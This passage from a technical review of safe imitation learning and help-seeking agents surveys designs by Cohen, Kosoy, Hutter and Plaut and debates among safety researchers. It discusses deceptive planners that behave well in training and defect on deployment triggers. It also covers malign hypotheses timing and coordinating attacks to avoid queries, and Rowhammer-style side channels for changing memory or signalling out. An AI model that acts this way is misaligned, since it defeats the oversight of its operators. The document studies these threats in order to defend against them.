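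Kosoy's setting is a special case. Let P be Q with the malign hypotheses removed and the remaining weights rescaled to sum to one. If the malign hypotheses have combined weight at most ε, the condition holds with k = 1/(1 − ε), which is about 1.001 for ε = 2^−10. If they hold 99.9% of the weight, k is 1,000.

MIRI describes the condition as splitting the learner's beliefs into components, one of which is right, though the learner doesn't know which. The condition still requires realizability, because Q must give positive weight to every rule that P could produce. The talk reports unfinished work. Its initial results suggest that a learner can do fairly well while avoiding catastrophes in at least some settings, such as learning from a stream of labelled examples.

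### How large is the ratio?

If the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of description length, the ratio of malign to true weight depends on the difference in length. If the malign hypotheses together weigh as much as a single program 20 bits shorter than the true one, the ratio is 2^20, about a million. If the difference is 100 bits, the ratio is 2^100, and a demonstrator answering a billion queries per second would need about 40 trillion years to answer that many.

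Christiano assigned "significant probability" to a ratio of 2^100 or more, and believed that Eliezer Yudkowsky did too. If models are a trillion bits long, 100 bits is one part in ten billion. Christiano would be surprised if the shortest honest model and the shortest effective malign one were that close in length, unless a model's skills separate very cleanly from its values.

In the same discussion, safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave a toy model that supports the same conclusion. Two planners use the same reasoning machinery and differ only in their goals, so the difference in their lengths is roughly the difference in length between those goals. An honest planner's goal must fully state what people want, while a deceptive planner can have almost any goal, including a very short one, because it will behave well during training for strategic reasons.

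Cohen expected the difference to favour the honest model, because the part of a malign hypothesis that works out the person's behaviour is itself an honest model and should be shorter than the whole. Christiano answered that a part of a program can be longer than the program. The shortest description of a person might be a short program that writes out a long one and then runs it. The long program, which literally simulates the person, is then a part of the short one. One could try to repair the argument by extracting an honest model from whatever reasoning the malign hypothesis uses to compress the person, but Christiano considered that step the whole difficulty. If it worked, developers could use the shortest model without further defence. Cohen replied that the shortest model would most likely be enough, and that the imitator was for the case in which it wasn't.

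Cohen also asked what would happen if the data came from the malign model. If some malign model always outweighs the truth, a second malign model should outweigh the first, a third the second, and so on. Christiano saw no reason for the pattern to repeat. The first malign model outweighs the truth because its inhabitants reason with a better prior than the learner's, and they can use that advantage only once.

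Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, rebut six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would cause extinction. One of them is Christiano's 2016 argument about beings in simulated universes, which they call the Cartesian demon argument, while noting that Christiano considers it only possibly correct for the systems people will end up building. They compare three explanations of a set of human actions:

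- The direct explanation states how Earth works and where on Earth the data come from.
- The sampling explanation says what makes a world important and exploitable, which such world Earth is, and where in it the data come from.
- The broadcast explanation is the same as the sampling one, except that intelligent beings somewhere else are choosing the important world and broadcasting its data.

The beings were supposed to have an advantage because they concentrate on worlds that matter. Cohen and Hutter reply that an honest hypothesis can concentrate on the same worlds without the beings, so the sampling explanation should be shorter than the broadcast one. The beings must also pick out the same spot on Earth, so the broadcast explanation doesn't locate the data with a shorter description. Intelligence alone wouldn't lead the beings to set up such a broadcast. They would also have to not mind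 that it uses resources, that it would probably fail, and that they couldn't check whether it worked. Cohen and Hutter add that if the broadcast explanation were the shortest, we should believe it about our own lives.

The sixth argument concerns the possibility that a trained neural network could contain a hidden planner that imitates people during training and plans to act differently later. Such a network must also contain a part that computes what a human would do. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's output, which is trivial. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect training to replace the planner with something simpler or more useful, though they admit that this argument is not conclusive.

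Cohen had roughly estimated both sides of this comparison in a 2021 exchange with Christiano that the paper cites. He gave the broadcast explanation about 18 bits for the beings to evolve, 18 for them to do so before their universe's output began, 40 for them to control that output, 15 for them to decide to broadcast data from important worlds, and 5 for them to do so in order to betray the predictor. The total is 96 bits, whereas a program that picks out important data directly would take about 30. On these figures, the malign hypotheses would have about 2^−66 of the honest one's weight.

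But Cohen gave each figure a wide range. The low ends for the broadcast explanation add up to 47 bits, and the high end for the direct program is 100, which would make the ratio 2^53. Christiano also disputed the comparison. The last two steps imply that only about one in a million such civilizations would try, which he thought surprisingly low. And a short program could scan many worlds for whatever signal is easiest to recognize, and beings who wanted influence could then produce that signal on purpose. Cohen's first impression was that scanning for such signals and scanning for important data differ by only 8 to 15 bits.

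The disagreement is about a few dozen bits in descriptions that nobody can write down. Each bit doubles or halves the ratio, and with it the worst-case number of queries, so these estimates are too imprecise to show whether the design is practical.

### Changing the prior

Kosoy at first thought that a large ratio would be self-refuting, because if malign simulations explained the data that much better, we would probably be living in one, and AI risk would be a minor concern by comparison. Christiano replied that the shortest good predictor might focus on the parts of reality that matter for its predictions, even if reality itself doesn't work that way. Kosoy later withdrew the argument because a malign hypothesis can explain why the learner finds itself at a point suited to an attack. This shortens the "bridge rules", the part of a hypothesis that connects a simulated universe to the learner's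 own data.

Kosoy then proposed a different prior, which first draws a universe from the usual simplicity prior. Next, it draws a number n from a distribution that often gives very large values, and builds a random machine with n internal states. The machine reads the universe's output one symbol at a time and turns it into the learner's data. Even a large machine lowers a hypothesis's prior probability only slightly, so an honest hypothesis can have complicated bridge rules, and the malign hypothesis loses its advantage.

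Christiano had tried something similar and found a problem with "giant" universes that run every possible computation. Simple bridge rules could then select any of those computations, including a malign one. Kosoy answered that the prior penalizes machines only slightly for being large but heavily for having specific states. Selecting an n-bit program takes about n particular states, and a random machine with m states contains them with a probability of about m^−n. For a 100-bit program and a 1,000-state machine, this is about 2^−997, compared with 2^−100 for specifying the program directly.

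Christiano remained wary of trying to write down the right prior, because an attacker might exploit any remaining gap. Kosoy thought most gaps would be harmless, because attackers whose universes fit a bias in the prior would tend to share that bias and aim at similar universes. The bias would then raise or lower ε and δ together. Christiano preferred learners that can reason as well as any attacker inside their hypotheses. If an attacker realizes that certain decisions matter more and simulates only those, the learner should be able to realize this too and adjust its weights.

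### One heavy hypothesis or many light ones

A single malign hypothesis with a million times the weight of the true one can force only one query, because its first error eliminates it. This holds as long as the learner still consults the true hypothesis. Cohen noted that this limits how much the weight ratio matters. The learner needs a million queries only if the malign weight is spread over a million hypotheses that err in different rounds.

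Christiano answered that if a malign hypothesis has a large weight, there are many malign hypotheses. If a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, adding up to 100 bits of padding gives about 2^100 variants, each with at least as much weight as the true hypothesis. Cohen accepted this.

The extra bits increase the number of queries only if they change when each variant errs. If the bits do nothing, all the copies err in the same round and one query eliminates them. Christiano mentioned that the bits could be useful ones, and 100 bits are enough to give each of 2^100 variants a different round in which to err. So a malign program much shorter than the true one can produce a full set of rivals, provided that the variants do err in different rounds.

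### When would a malign hypothesis strike?

Cohen doubted that malign hypotheses would spread out their attacks. Some moments are much better for an attack than others, so many malign hypotheses should attack at the same ones, and a single query would then remove them all. Spreading out uses up the demonstrator's patience, which helps the malign hypotheses that remain but not the ones already removed for erring early. Cohen therefore called spreading out a public good among malign hypotheses, and public goods tend to go unprovided.

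Christiano found this self-defeating. A competent malign hypothesis would err only when it had a reasonable chance of avoiding a query. If all the malign hypotheses chose the best moments to err and the learner always queried then, they would do better to choose slightly worse moments. Cohen compared this to firms whose competition drives prices down to cost, though all of them would prefer to keep their profits. Christiano answered that those firms had no other way to profit from their machines, while malign hypotheses have other moments to choose from. A closer comparison would be firms that can choose among more countries than there are firms. None of them would enter a market with no profit left while another country still offered some.

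Christiano then gave a lower bound on the harm. Suppose the operators will answer only a billion queries, and there are a billion competent malign hypotheses. If the learner does not query at one of the billion most damaging opportunities for an attack, some malign hypothesis could have attacked there, and if none did, one of them made a mistake. The operators should therefore expect at least about as much damage as an attack at the billionth most damaging opportunity would do.

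The learner might also query at random. With two billion malign hypotheses and the same budget, there is at least one of the two billion best opportunities on which the learner queries with probability 1/2 or less, so the expected loss is at least half the value of the two-billionth best. Christiano said that the argument wasn't fully formal, since it assumes that no single hypothesis has much effect on when the learner queries.

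Cohen objected that the learner doesn't have to decide in advance which moments to guard, because any attack causes a query as long as the true hypothesis is in the top set. A malign hypothesis can settle for minor influence over probabilities, or it can wait and hope that the others attack first and that the operators quietly raise the caution parameter α after the billionth query. Cohen asked why any of them would go first. They would also learn that α was low, since they would see a query each time one of the others failed.

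Christiano's argument assumes that the operators stop after a fixed number of queries, at which point the hypotheses that waited can attack, whereas Cohen's assumes that they never stop, so waiting gains nothing. The number of queries can still be very large in Cohen's version, because a malign hypothesis with no good options may err anyway, and the worst-case count doesn't depend on its motives. Hypotheses with different goals might also disagree about which moment is best, which would spread out their errors without any cooperation.

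Hubinger asked why capable deceptive models wouldn't solve this coordination problem. Cohen replied that the models act only once and cannot influence each other. If two of them cooperate by spreading out, a third gains just as much without contributing, and such free riders certainly exist in the hypothesis class. Hubinger answered that cooperators exist there too and should outlast the free riders over time. The cooperators could copy the true hypothesis perfectly until it drops out of the top set, then attack together. Cohen compared the free riders to people who pick the fruit on public trees just before it ripens, leaving nothing for those who wait. The theorem on keeping the true hypothesis makes the joint attack unlikely when α is far below that hypothesis's prior weight. If α is too high, the attack could come quite soon.

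Another commenter suggested that malign hypotheses might cooperate because they partly share goals. One of them might prefer that a random other malign model take control, rather than accept a 0.1% chance of taking control itself and a 99.9% chance that the operators shut everything down. Cohen thought this possible but rare, because a model with its own goals would probably value a world run by a random other model about as little as one run by humans.

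Cohen preferred to judge the design by the long-run share of rounds with a query, not by the total number of queries. A million queries over a billion rounds is 0.1%, which a demonstrator might tolerate. But with a ratio of 2^100 and errors that never coincide, there would be enough malign hypotheses to force a query in all billion rounds.

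## When asking is itself risky: trusted sources, traps and delays

All the query counts so far assume that asking is harmless, meaning that the source gives a good answer and nothing changes while the learner waits for it. Kosoy's threshold rule requires this as an explicit assumption, while the theorems about the deferring imitator avoid it by taking the demonstrator's own behaviour as the standard. The assumption matters little for a program that predicts digits, but far more for an agent that drives a car or performs surgery, because some of that agent's mistakes are permanent.

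### Worlds with traps

Theorists often judge a reinforcement-learning agent by its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow in proportion to time, however well the agent acts afterwards. In Kosoy's example, an agent gets a reward of 1 per round as long as it takes action a, while action b moves it permanently to a state where the reward is 0. In a second world, the effects of a and b are swapped. If the agent doesn't know which world it is in, no rule for choosing between a and b works in both.

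Most regret guarantees assume either that there are no traps or that time is divided into episodes, so that a fatal error in one doesn't affect the next. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed this way eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they learn about an action by trying it. This may be acceptable in a simulation, but a simulation doesn't capture every detail of a spaceship or an operating theatre.

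The agent therefore needs knowledge from outside. For any task a person can do, somebody already has that knowledge, but it is often partly intuitive and hard to write down, so Kosoy lets the agent hand over single actions to an advisor and watch what the advisor does.

### Delegating to a sane advisor

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses. Each one describes how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. The numbers of states and actions are also finite. The advisor has to be "ε-sane", which means two things in every state:

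- The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value.
- The advisor takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

An advisor who meets these conditions may still perform quite badly. If there are no traps, an advisor who picks actions at random is sane as long as ε is small enough, so an agent that always delegated could do poorly.

The agent divides time into intervals and repeats these steps:

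1. At the start of an interval, it draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to posterior weight, and adopts the policy that is optimal under it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether any surviving hypothesis gives the advisor zero probability of taking that action in that state. If none does, the agent acts. If one does, it delegates.
3. It updates its weights on everything it observes and discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η.

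If step 3 eliminates the hypothesis the agent is following, the agent takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, or delegates if none does. The check applies the consensus rule to the question "might the advisor do this?"

Suppose an agent has two equally weighted hypotheses about a lever. Under the first, pulling it gives a reward of 1 per round forever, and the advisor pulls it with probability 0.1. Under the second, the lever is a trap, and the advisor never pulls it. Leaving it alone gives a reward of 0.5 under both. When the agent draws the first hypothesis, it plans to pull the lever, but because the advisor would never do so under the second, the agent delegates to the advisor. If the advisor pulls the lever, the trap hypothesis is ruled out. If the advisor leaves it alone, the odds on the first hypothesis fall by a tenth, and after 44 such rounds they have fallen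 about a hundredfold.

Kosoy's limit on delegations generalizes this example. The agent delegates only when hypotheses holding a substantial share of the weight disagree about what the advisor might do, so it gains information at least on the order of η·ε from each delegation. Its initial uncertainty is ln N, so it can delegate only about ln N/(η·ε) times.

With suitable settings, the share of achievable reward that the agent loses shrinks like H^(−1/4), where H is the number of rounds over which it plans, and the number of delegations grows like H^(1/4). At 100 million rounds, these factors are 1/100 and 100. But the regret bound also contains a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. Even ignoring the other constants, the bound is therefore uninformative until H exceeds roughly N⁶, which is a million rounds for 10 hypotheses and 10¹⁸ for 1,000. The agent may also discard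 the true hypothesis, with probability up to η·(N − 1), and could then enter a trap.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

The main restriction in Kosoy's theorem is that the lists of states and hypotheses are finite. Cohen and Hutter (2020) remove it in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent can use any countable class of world-models, even all computable ones, and a model's predictions can depend on the entire history. The class must contain the true world, and a separate class of mentor-models must contain the mentor's policy.

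The agent ranks the world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. The table shows a case with a familiar procedure and a valve that nobody has opened, with rewards from 0 to 1.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Familiar procedure | New valve |
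|---|---|---|---|
| True world | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Same world, but all reward stops once the valve opens | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Another model | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Worst case at β = 0.8** | | **0.6** | **0.9** |
| **Worst case at β = 0.95** | | **0.6** | **0** |

At β = 0.8 the agent considers only the true world and opens the valve. At β = 0.95 it also considers the second model and keeps to the familiar procedure, although opening the valve would be better.

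An agent like this would never try anything new, so it needs the mentor to do that. In each round it draws one world-model and one mentor-model from its posterior and computes the reward this mentor would earn in this world. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. If the draw gives the mentor 0.9, the agent's worst case is 0.6, and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.15. If the mentor then opens the valve and reward continues, this refutes the second model, and the agent may open the valve itself from then on. The agent also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero for every policy.

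The safety theorem rests on models like the second one in the table. For an event E that has never happened, consider a copy of the true world in which all reward stops as soon as E happens. Until then, the copy and the true world make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. As long as the copy is in the agent's set, any policy that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent prefers something else or defers. The argument that keeps the true hypothesis in the imitator's top set then gives

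probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) / (prior weight of the copy).

If the copy's prior weight is 2^−50, a risk of 1% requires 1 − β to be about 9 × 10^−18, so the agent has to consider almost all of its posterior. The advantage is that nobody has to define the event or recognize it when it happens. The class only has to contain the copy, which requires the event to be simple enough to compute. Cohen and Hutter summarize the result as "pessimists respect precedent".

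The minimum also protects the agent from malign world-models, much as the imitator's minimum does. As long as the true world is in the set, no malign model can make a policy look better than it is, but one can make good policies look worse and so steer the agent away from them. If malign models predict zero reward for everything, the agent defers to the mentor, and the next reward rules out every model that predicted zero after the mentor's action. A malign model that predicts disaster only after actions nobody takes can remain in the set indefinitely.

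Cohen and Hutter also prove that, in the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of deferring goes to zero, but they give no rates. The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent already in a trap satisfies the guarantee if it does as well as the mentor would from inside the trap. Only the precedent theorem offers protection against entering a trap.

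The agent doesn't simply imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. At every level of pessimism β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer would eventually be certain that the mentor wasn't choosing, though here the agent does better than the mentor.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

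Both of these agents compute a Bayesian posterior, which is feasible only for small classes. Plaut and colleagues do without one. In their model, μₜ is the probability of getting through round t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before, so the chance of surviving all T rounds is the product

μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T.

The learner's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. A 99.9% chance of surviving each round gives only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The usual goal, that the average loss per round approach zero, is therefore too weak, and Plaut and colleagues require the total loss to approach zero as T grows. The learner never observes μ, since in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened.

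Their negative result holds even when the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. They divide this range into equal sections and choose which of two actions is correct separately for each one, so a query in one section teaches the learner nothing about the others. The correct action is always safe, while the wrong one is safe at the section's edges but slightly risky toward the middle. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and a few hundred queries, the learner has to guess in nearly every section and is wrong about half the time. If the risk equals the distance from the nearest edge, each wrong guess has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. After half a million wrong guesses, the learner's chance of survival is about e^−12.5, or four in a million, while the mentor is certain to survive.

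The construction needs many more sections than queries, but many fewer sections than rounds. With a million sections, the risk within each would be so small that even a learner that was always wrong would survive with a probability of about 0.78. The construction also needs a mentor whose choices can follow any pattern across the sections. The positive result excludes this by requiring the mentor's policy to come from a known, learnable class.

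The other requirement of the positive result is "local generalization". If the mentor took an action in situation x′, then the same action in situation x is at most L·‖x − x′‖ riskier than what the mentor would do in x, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good description of the situation would have to place the two spots far apart. The learner only has to measure how far a new situation is from the nearest relevant one in its records, and doesn't need that description or the value of L.

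The learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy and uses the weights to propose an action. It then looks for an earlier query in which the mentor took that action in a similar situation. If it finds none within a set distance, it asks the mentor and records the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also queries at random in a small fraction of rounds to keep correcting the weights. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the risk each one adds. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the version in the 2025 sequel makes on the order of 30 mistakes, each with an added risk of at most 0.001·L, for a total of about 0.03·L, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants.

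Because this isn't a consensus rule, the learner will probably take a wrong action if malign policies holding 90% of the weight all propose it and the mentor once took it in a similar situation. Only the assumption of local generalization limits the damage. It rules out situations that look familiar but in which the usual action is fatal, and a malign hypothesis that waits for a particular date or password would exploit exactly those situations. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor were fatal, the learner would have to make no mistakes at all, which they show to be impossible even for classes that are learnable in the ordinary sense.

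### From survival to reward

An agent that only has to survive can often do so by standing still. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show that the same learner also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor in worlds with traps. They compare the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when each acts separately from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches a good state and the agent falls into a trap, the comparison counts the reward the agent loses in every later round.

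The proof splits the agent's loss into the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the same states and the loss from ending up in worse states. For the second part, they reuse the survival theorem, which holds for every admissible definition of risk. They define risk here as how far an action shifts the probabilities of the next states away from those the mentor's action would produce. The agent's total loss is then at most T + 1 times its loss in the survival problem. They believe this is the first guarantee of its kind for worlds with traps and infinitely many states. Kosoy's bounds, they note, apply only to worlds with finitely many states, where an agent with enough time can ask about every state.

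If a situation has n features, the fraction of rounds with a query and the average loss per round both shrink only like T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both therefore fall much more slowly as the number of features grows.

| Features n | Rounds until the factor reaches 1/10 | Factor after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 0.03 |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10²² | 0.53 |
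| 100 | 10²⁰² | 0.93 |

Plaut and colleagues describe these bounds as "only barely sublinear" for large n. The learner starts with no data, so its queries have to cover the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues expect an initial data set to help a great deal, but they concede that the algorithm needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

### What each design asks of the source

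The four designs trust the source in different ways.

| Design | What the source must be like | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring imitator | Any policy in the class, random or not | Nearly the source's behaviour |
| Delegative agent | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | Nearly the best possible reward |
| Pessimistic agent | Any policy in the class | Eventually at least the source's reward, and probably no unprecedented events of its own making |
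| Familiarity-based learner | A fixed rule from a known learnable class, whose answers carry over to similar situations | Nearly the source's safety and reward |

None of these designs requires the source to judge the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter argue that this is an advantage because a mentor who watches and intervenes, as in other designs, may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster. The same mentor could still be trusted to choose actions, because such a sequence may be too complicated to stumble into. In the discussion under his post, Cohen described his approach and Kosoy's as monitoring uncertainty and avoiding problems beforehand, rather than correcting them afterwards.

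Real advisors make mistakes, and the designs differ most in what happens when they do. Suppose that in the lever example the advisor mistakenly pulls the lever once in a million rounds when it is a trap. Under the trap hypothesis, the probability that the advisor pulls the lever is then 10^−6 instead of 0, which is enough to pass Kosoy's check. The first time the agent draws the other hypothesis, it pulls the lever without asking. If the lever is a trap, there is a 50% chance that this causes a disaster in the first interval.

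One fix would be to delegate unless every surviving hypothesis gives the advisor at least, say, a 0.01 probability of taking the action the agent is considering. In this example the agent would then delegate as before, and the advisor's mistakes would create a total risk of about 44 in a million over 44 delegations. The fix works only if the advisor chooses the best action clearly more often than it errs. Kosoy's 2019 theorem doesn't cover this fix, because the theorem assumes that the advisor never enters a trap.

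The pessimistic agent's theorem covers only events that the agent would be the first to cause. If the mentor causes one by accident and reward continues, the continued reward refutes the model that predicted zero reward, and the agent is free to cause the event as often as it expects to gain reward from it. This is harmless if the accident was harmless, but not if the damage builds up slowly or repeated accidents are worse than one. When the mentor slips, the familiarity-based learner stores the wrong answer and then treats that action as familiar in every similar situation. This learner also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed rule, so it doesn't allow for random slips.

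The deferring imitator copes better because it copies the probabilities of the demonstrator's actions, not just which actions the demonstrator might take. A slip that is rare for the demonstrator therefore stays rare for the imitator, as long as the true hypothesis is in its top set. But the imitator never becomes better than the demonstrator, as the delegative and pessimistic agents can.

Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they say, it may be better to avoid the application.

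### Sources who are captured, dead or absent

A source can also become permanently unreliable. Because the demonstrator's policy may depend on the whole history, a demonstrator who gives different answers after a threat or a bribe is formally still following the same policy, and an imitator that copies those answers behaves as the theorems guarantee. In Holtman's extreme case, the demonstrator is dead and the imitator copies them by doing nothing.

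As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the imitator cannot threaten or kill the demonstrator on its own unless the demonstrator might have taken the same action. Kosoy's sane advisor and a pessimistic agent with a large β provide similar protection. None of these protections works against an outsider who takes control of the trusted source, because each agent treats the source's answers as correct by definition.

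In all these models, a query is a bare signal, and the source sees only the situation. A practical system might also show the source what the disagreeing hypotheses predict. This would help a person who can't see what is at issue, but it would also let a malign hypothesis show that person text of its choosing. With a bare signal, a malign hypothesis can control only when to ask, and if it is deterministic, the true answer eliminates it.

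Sometimes the learner has no one to ask. Liaw and Plaut (2025) study this case in *Learning When Not to Learn*, and point out that it may be impractical for every AI system to have a human supervisor as more go into use. In each round, their learner can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or run a policy it has already learned, for a reward of at most 1 but possibly minus a million. The policy works well in the situations it was trained on, and its reward can change only gradually as situations become less like those.

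Unlike a query, abstaining gives the learner no information. Suppose that every situation is a distance of 1,000 from the training situations and there are 1,000 rounds. The policy might earn 1 everywhere, or its reward might fall by 1 per unit of distance, to −999. Trying it even once loses 999 in the bad case, and never trying it forgoes 1,000 in the good case. Liaw and Plaut prove that no learner can avoid a loss proportional to the number of rounds when all the situations are this remote. They also prove that if very remote situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, a learner that always runs the policy in the first round can have an infinite expected loss.

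Their own algorithm runs the policy only within a trusted distance of the training situations, and only where its past results don't already show harm. The trusted distance grows with the number of rounds. If the situations come from a fixed distribution, the average loss per round goes to zero, but the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The approach assumes that abstaining is always safe.

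### When waiting is dangerous

Waiting is rarely safe for a car in traffic, and asking for help carries the same risk because an answer takes time. In Kosoy's model the advisor acts in the same round in which the agent delegates, and in the models of Plaut and colleagues the mentor's answer arrives before the agent has to act, so the situation doesn't change before the answer arrives. In practice, the agent might reach a trap while it waits.

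One could model the delay by treating "wait for an answer" as an action with its own consequences. The agent would then need to check that waiting is safe, and it might find that neither acting nor waiting passes the check. Kosoy's agent delegates when no action passes its check, and the pessimistic agent defers when its worst-case value is zero, so both would refer their most urgent decisions to the source.

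In the discussion under Cohen's post, Christiano listed a larger version of this problem among the big open problems for the approach. He asked whether it is safe to wait and defer, or whether all the aligned systems are likely to block at the same time. Suppose that a million copies of an agent each query in one round out of a thousand. If the copies query independently, about 1,000 are waiting at any moment, and a staff of fixed size can serve them. But copies with the same data have the same plausible hypotheses, so a new kind of situation could make all million stop at once, even if the average query rate is the same. This would probably happen in a crisis, since that is when new kinds of situations occur. Malign hypotheses could also cause such a stoppage deliberately, by withholding their disagreement until it would do the most harm.

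Sharing answers would help when many copies face the same question, because one reply could let them all proceed. It would help less if each copy faced a different local problem, as in an evacuation, where each decision depends on which roads are open nearby.

Kosoy proposed to avoid having so many systems. Christiano's scenario involved controlling trillions of robots by counterfactual oversight, in which a system does what its overseer would approve of but consults the overseer only occasionally. Kosoy would begin with a single AI project that researches how to organize the world, and expected it to find a better solution than people could. A research project can usually wait a day for an answer, so blocking would do much less harm. The reply depends on having time for the research. If other developers are already running large numbers of systems that don't stop to ask, then delay is harmful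 even for a single careful project, and Kosoy and Christiano didn't settle how harmful it would be.

### Attacks through the computation itself

All the defences described so far control what the learner does with its hypotheses' predictions. But a computer has to run the hypotheses to get those predictions, and running a program takes time, draws power and heats the hardware. On some memory chips, reading one row often enough flips bits in the neighbouring rows, a flaw called Rowhammer. A malign hypothesis that models the computer it runs on might use such physical effects to change the learner's memory or send a signal outside, without ever making a wrong prediction.

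No output rule can stop this attack, because it happens before there is any output to compare. A low posterior weight doesn't stop it either, because an ideal Bayesian learner has to run every hypothesis to find out how well it fits the data, even those that will never reach the top set. Changing the caution parameter therefore makes no difference. The consensus design may even be more exposed than a learner that runs a single hypothesis, since it runs many more.

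Cohen's post shows where the theory assumes this won't happen. It argues that an agent can reason about the world without modeling its own computer. If the computer's walls don't break while the agent runs, a model of the outside world that takes them for granted is as true, for a Bayesian learner, as a model of everything. An attack through side effects breaks those walls. Any protection would have to come from the machine, for example from hardware that isolates each hypothesis and gives it a fixed amount of time and memory.

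## Replacing ideal Bayesian inference with sets of trained models

The guarantees for the deferring imitator assume that the learner can weigh and rank every hypothesis in its class. Nobody can do this for a class as broad as the neural networks that developers train. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network fits the data. This produces a single hypothesis, with no posterior probabilities and no other hypotheses to compare its answers with.

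### The local-search objection

In the discussion under Cohen's post, Evan Hubinger objected that Cohen had assumed a solution to the problem, because nobody can guarantee that a trained network reasons like a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, answered that Bayesian updating stood for the training process, not the trained network. Training selects among models of the demonstrator, and it could select a malign one. Hubinger accepted this but still objected that training is a local search, which moves from one network to a similar one and stops at the easiest network to find that behaves well on the data. He expected developers to prefer this to anything like a Bayesian search for almost any amount of computation, because it is so much more efficient. The outcome then resembles the single hypothesis with the most weight, which is what the imitator follows at α = 1. If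 the easiest network to find is malign, having an honest one elsewhere in the class doesn't help.

Kosoy thought the contrast was too sharp, because any learning algorithm that works well must behave roughly like Bayesian inference for some rich prior. Developers could train from many random starting points, or evolve a population of networks and check how well its members agree. They could also train a second network to make the opposite prediction and compare how quickly the two converge. If the second network fits the data almost as easily, the question is open and the learner should query.

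Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and that the differences between runs seem to shrink as networks grow. Cohen pointed out that people generate many hypotheses and design experiments to separate them, so a search that found only the network that was easiest to find could hardly reach human-level intelligence. He expected any local search good enough for general intelligence to consider every model a person could think of. Hubinger answered that evolution doesn't reason about hypotheses but produced people who do, and that training could likewise find one network that does science. That network would compare hypotheses internally, where a consensus rule has no access to the comparison.

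Kosoy's other proposal needs no set of networks. It trains a single predictor on a large number of synthetic worlds, sampled from a simplicity prior, and rewards it for knowing when to abstain. A query earns 0, and a prediction earns

1 − (1 − δ) · max (pᵢ + ε)/(qᵢ + ε),

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of outcome i, qᵢ is its true probability, and δ and ε are small constants. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. The reward turns negative once the predictor overestimates any outcome by more than about 11%, and giving a probability of one half to something that cannot happen earns about −45. Like the imitator's minimum rule, this guards against overestimates. Kosoy called the formula "probably not quite right" but thought something in that direction might work.

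Hubinger objected that a malign network could earn the reward during training and err later, when it detects a signal that training can't fake, such as the factors of a large number nobody had yet factored. Kosoy answered that this predictor is trained only on synthetic worlds, never on the real one. If the real world is a typical draw from the prior, the network can't distinguish deployment from another synthetic world. Running it in n such worlds, each for as long as the deployment will last, would reduce the chance of failure to about 1/n. Kosoy admitted that even this would take far too much computation, though not exponentially too much.

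They also disagreed about whether training could find such a predictor. Kosoy argued that a network that makes a false prediction on purpose must know it is false. A similar network could use that knowledge to abstain, and a search powerful enough to find the malign network should also be able to find the abstaining one. Hubinger thought the malign network would still be easier to find, because it could have almost any simple goal. In the end, both thought the difficulty was realizability. Kosoy's argument requires the real world to look like a draw from the prior, and Hubinger seriously doubted that this would hold in practice.

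Vlad Mikulik, another commenter, worried about treating the members of a large trained ensemble as samples from the posterior. The networks might coordinate, or share flaws from their common design and data, and then none of them would represent the demonstrator. Mikulik still felt safer with an ensemble than with one model. Cohen agreed that trained ensembles may have correlated errors, and claimed the result only "for idealized Bayesian reasoning".

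### Do separately trained models make separate mistakes?

The consensus rule fails only where every model makes the same mistake, so the thing to measure is how often models share mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same answer to questions both got wrong. Choosing among the wrong options at random would produce agreement rates of 12.7% on the first leaderboard and a third on the second, but the actual rates were 42% and 60%. Two models from different companies, with no public link known to Kim and colleagues, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Models from the same company shared more errors, and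 so did pairs of accurate models, even after controlling for company, architecture and size.

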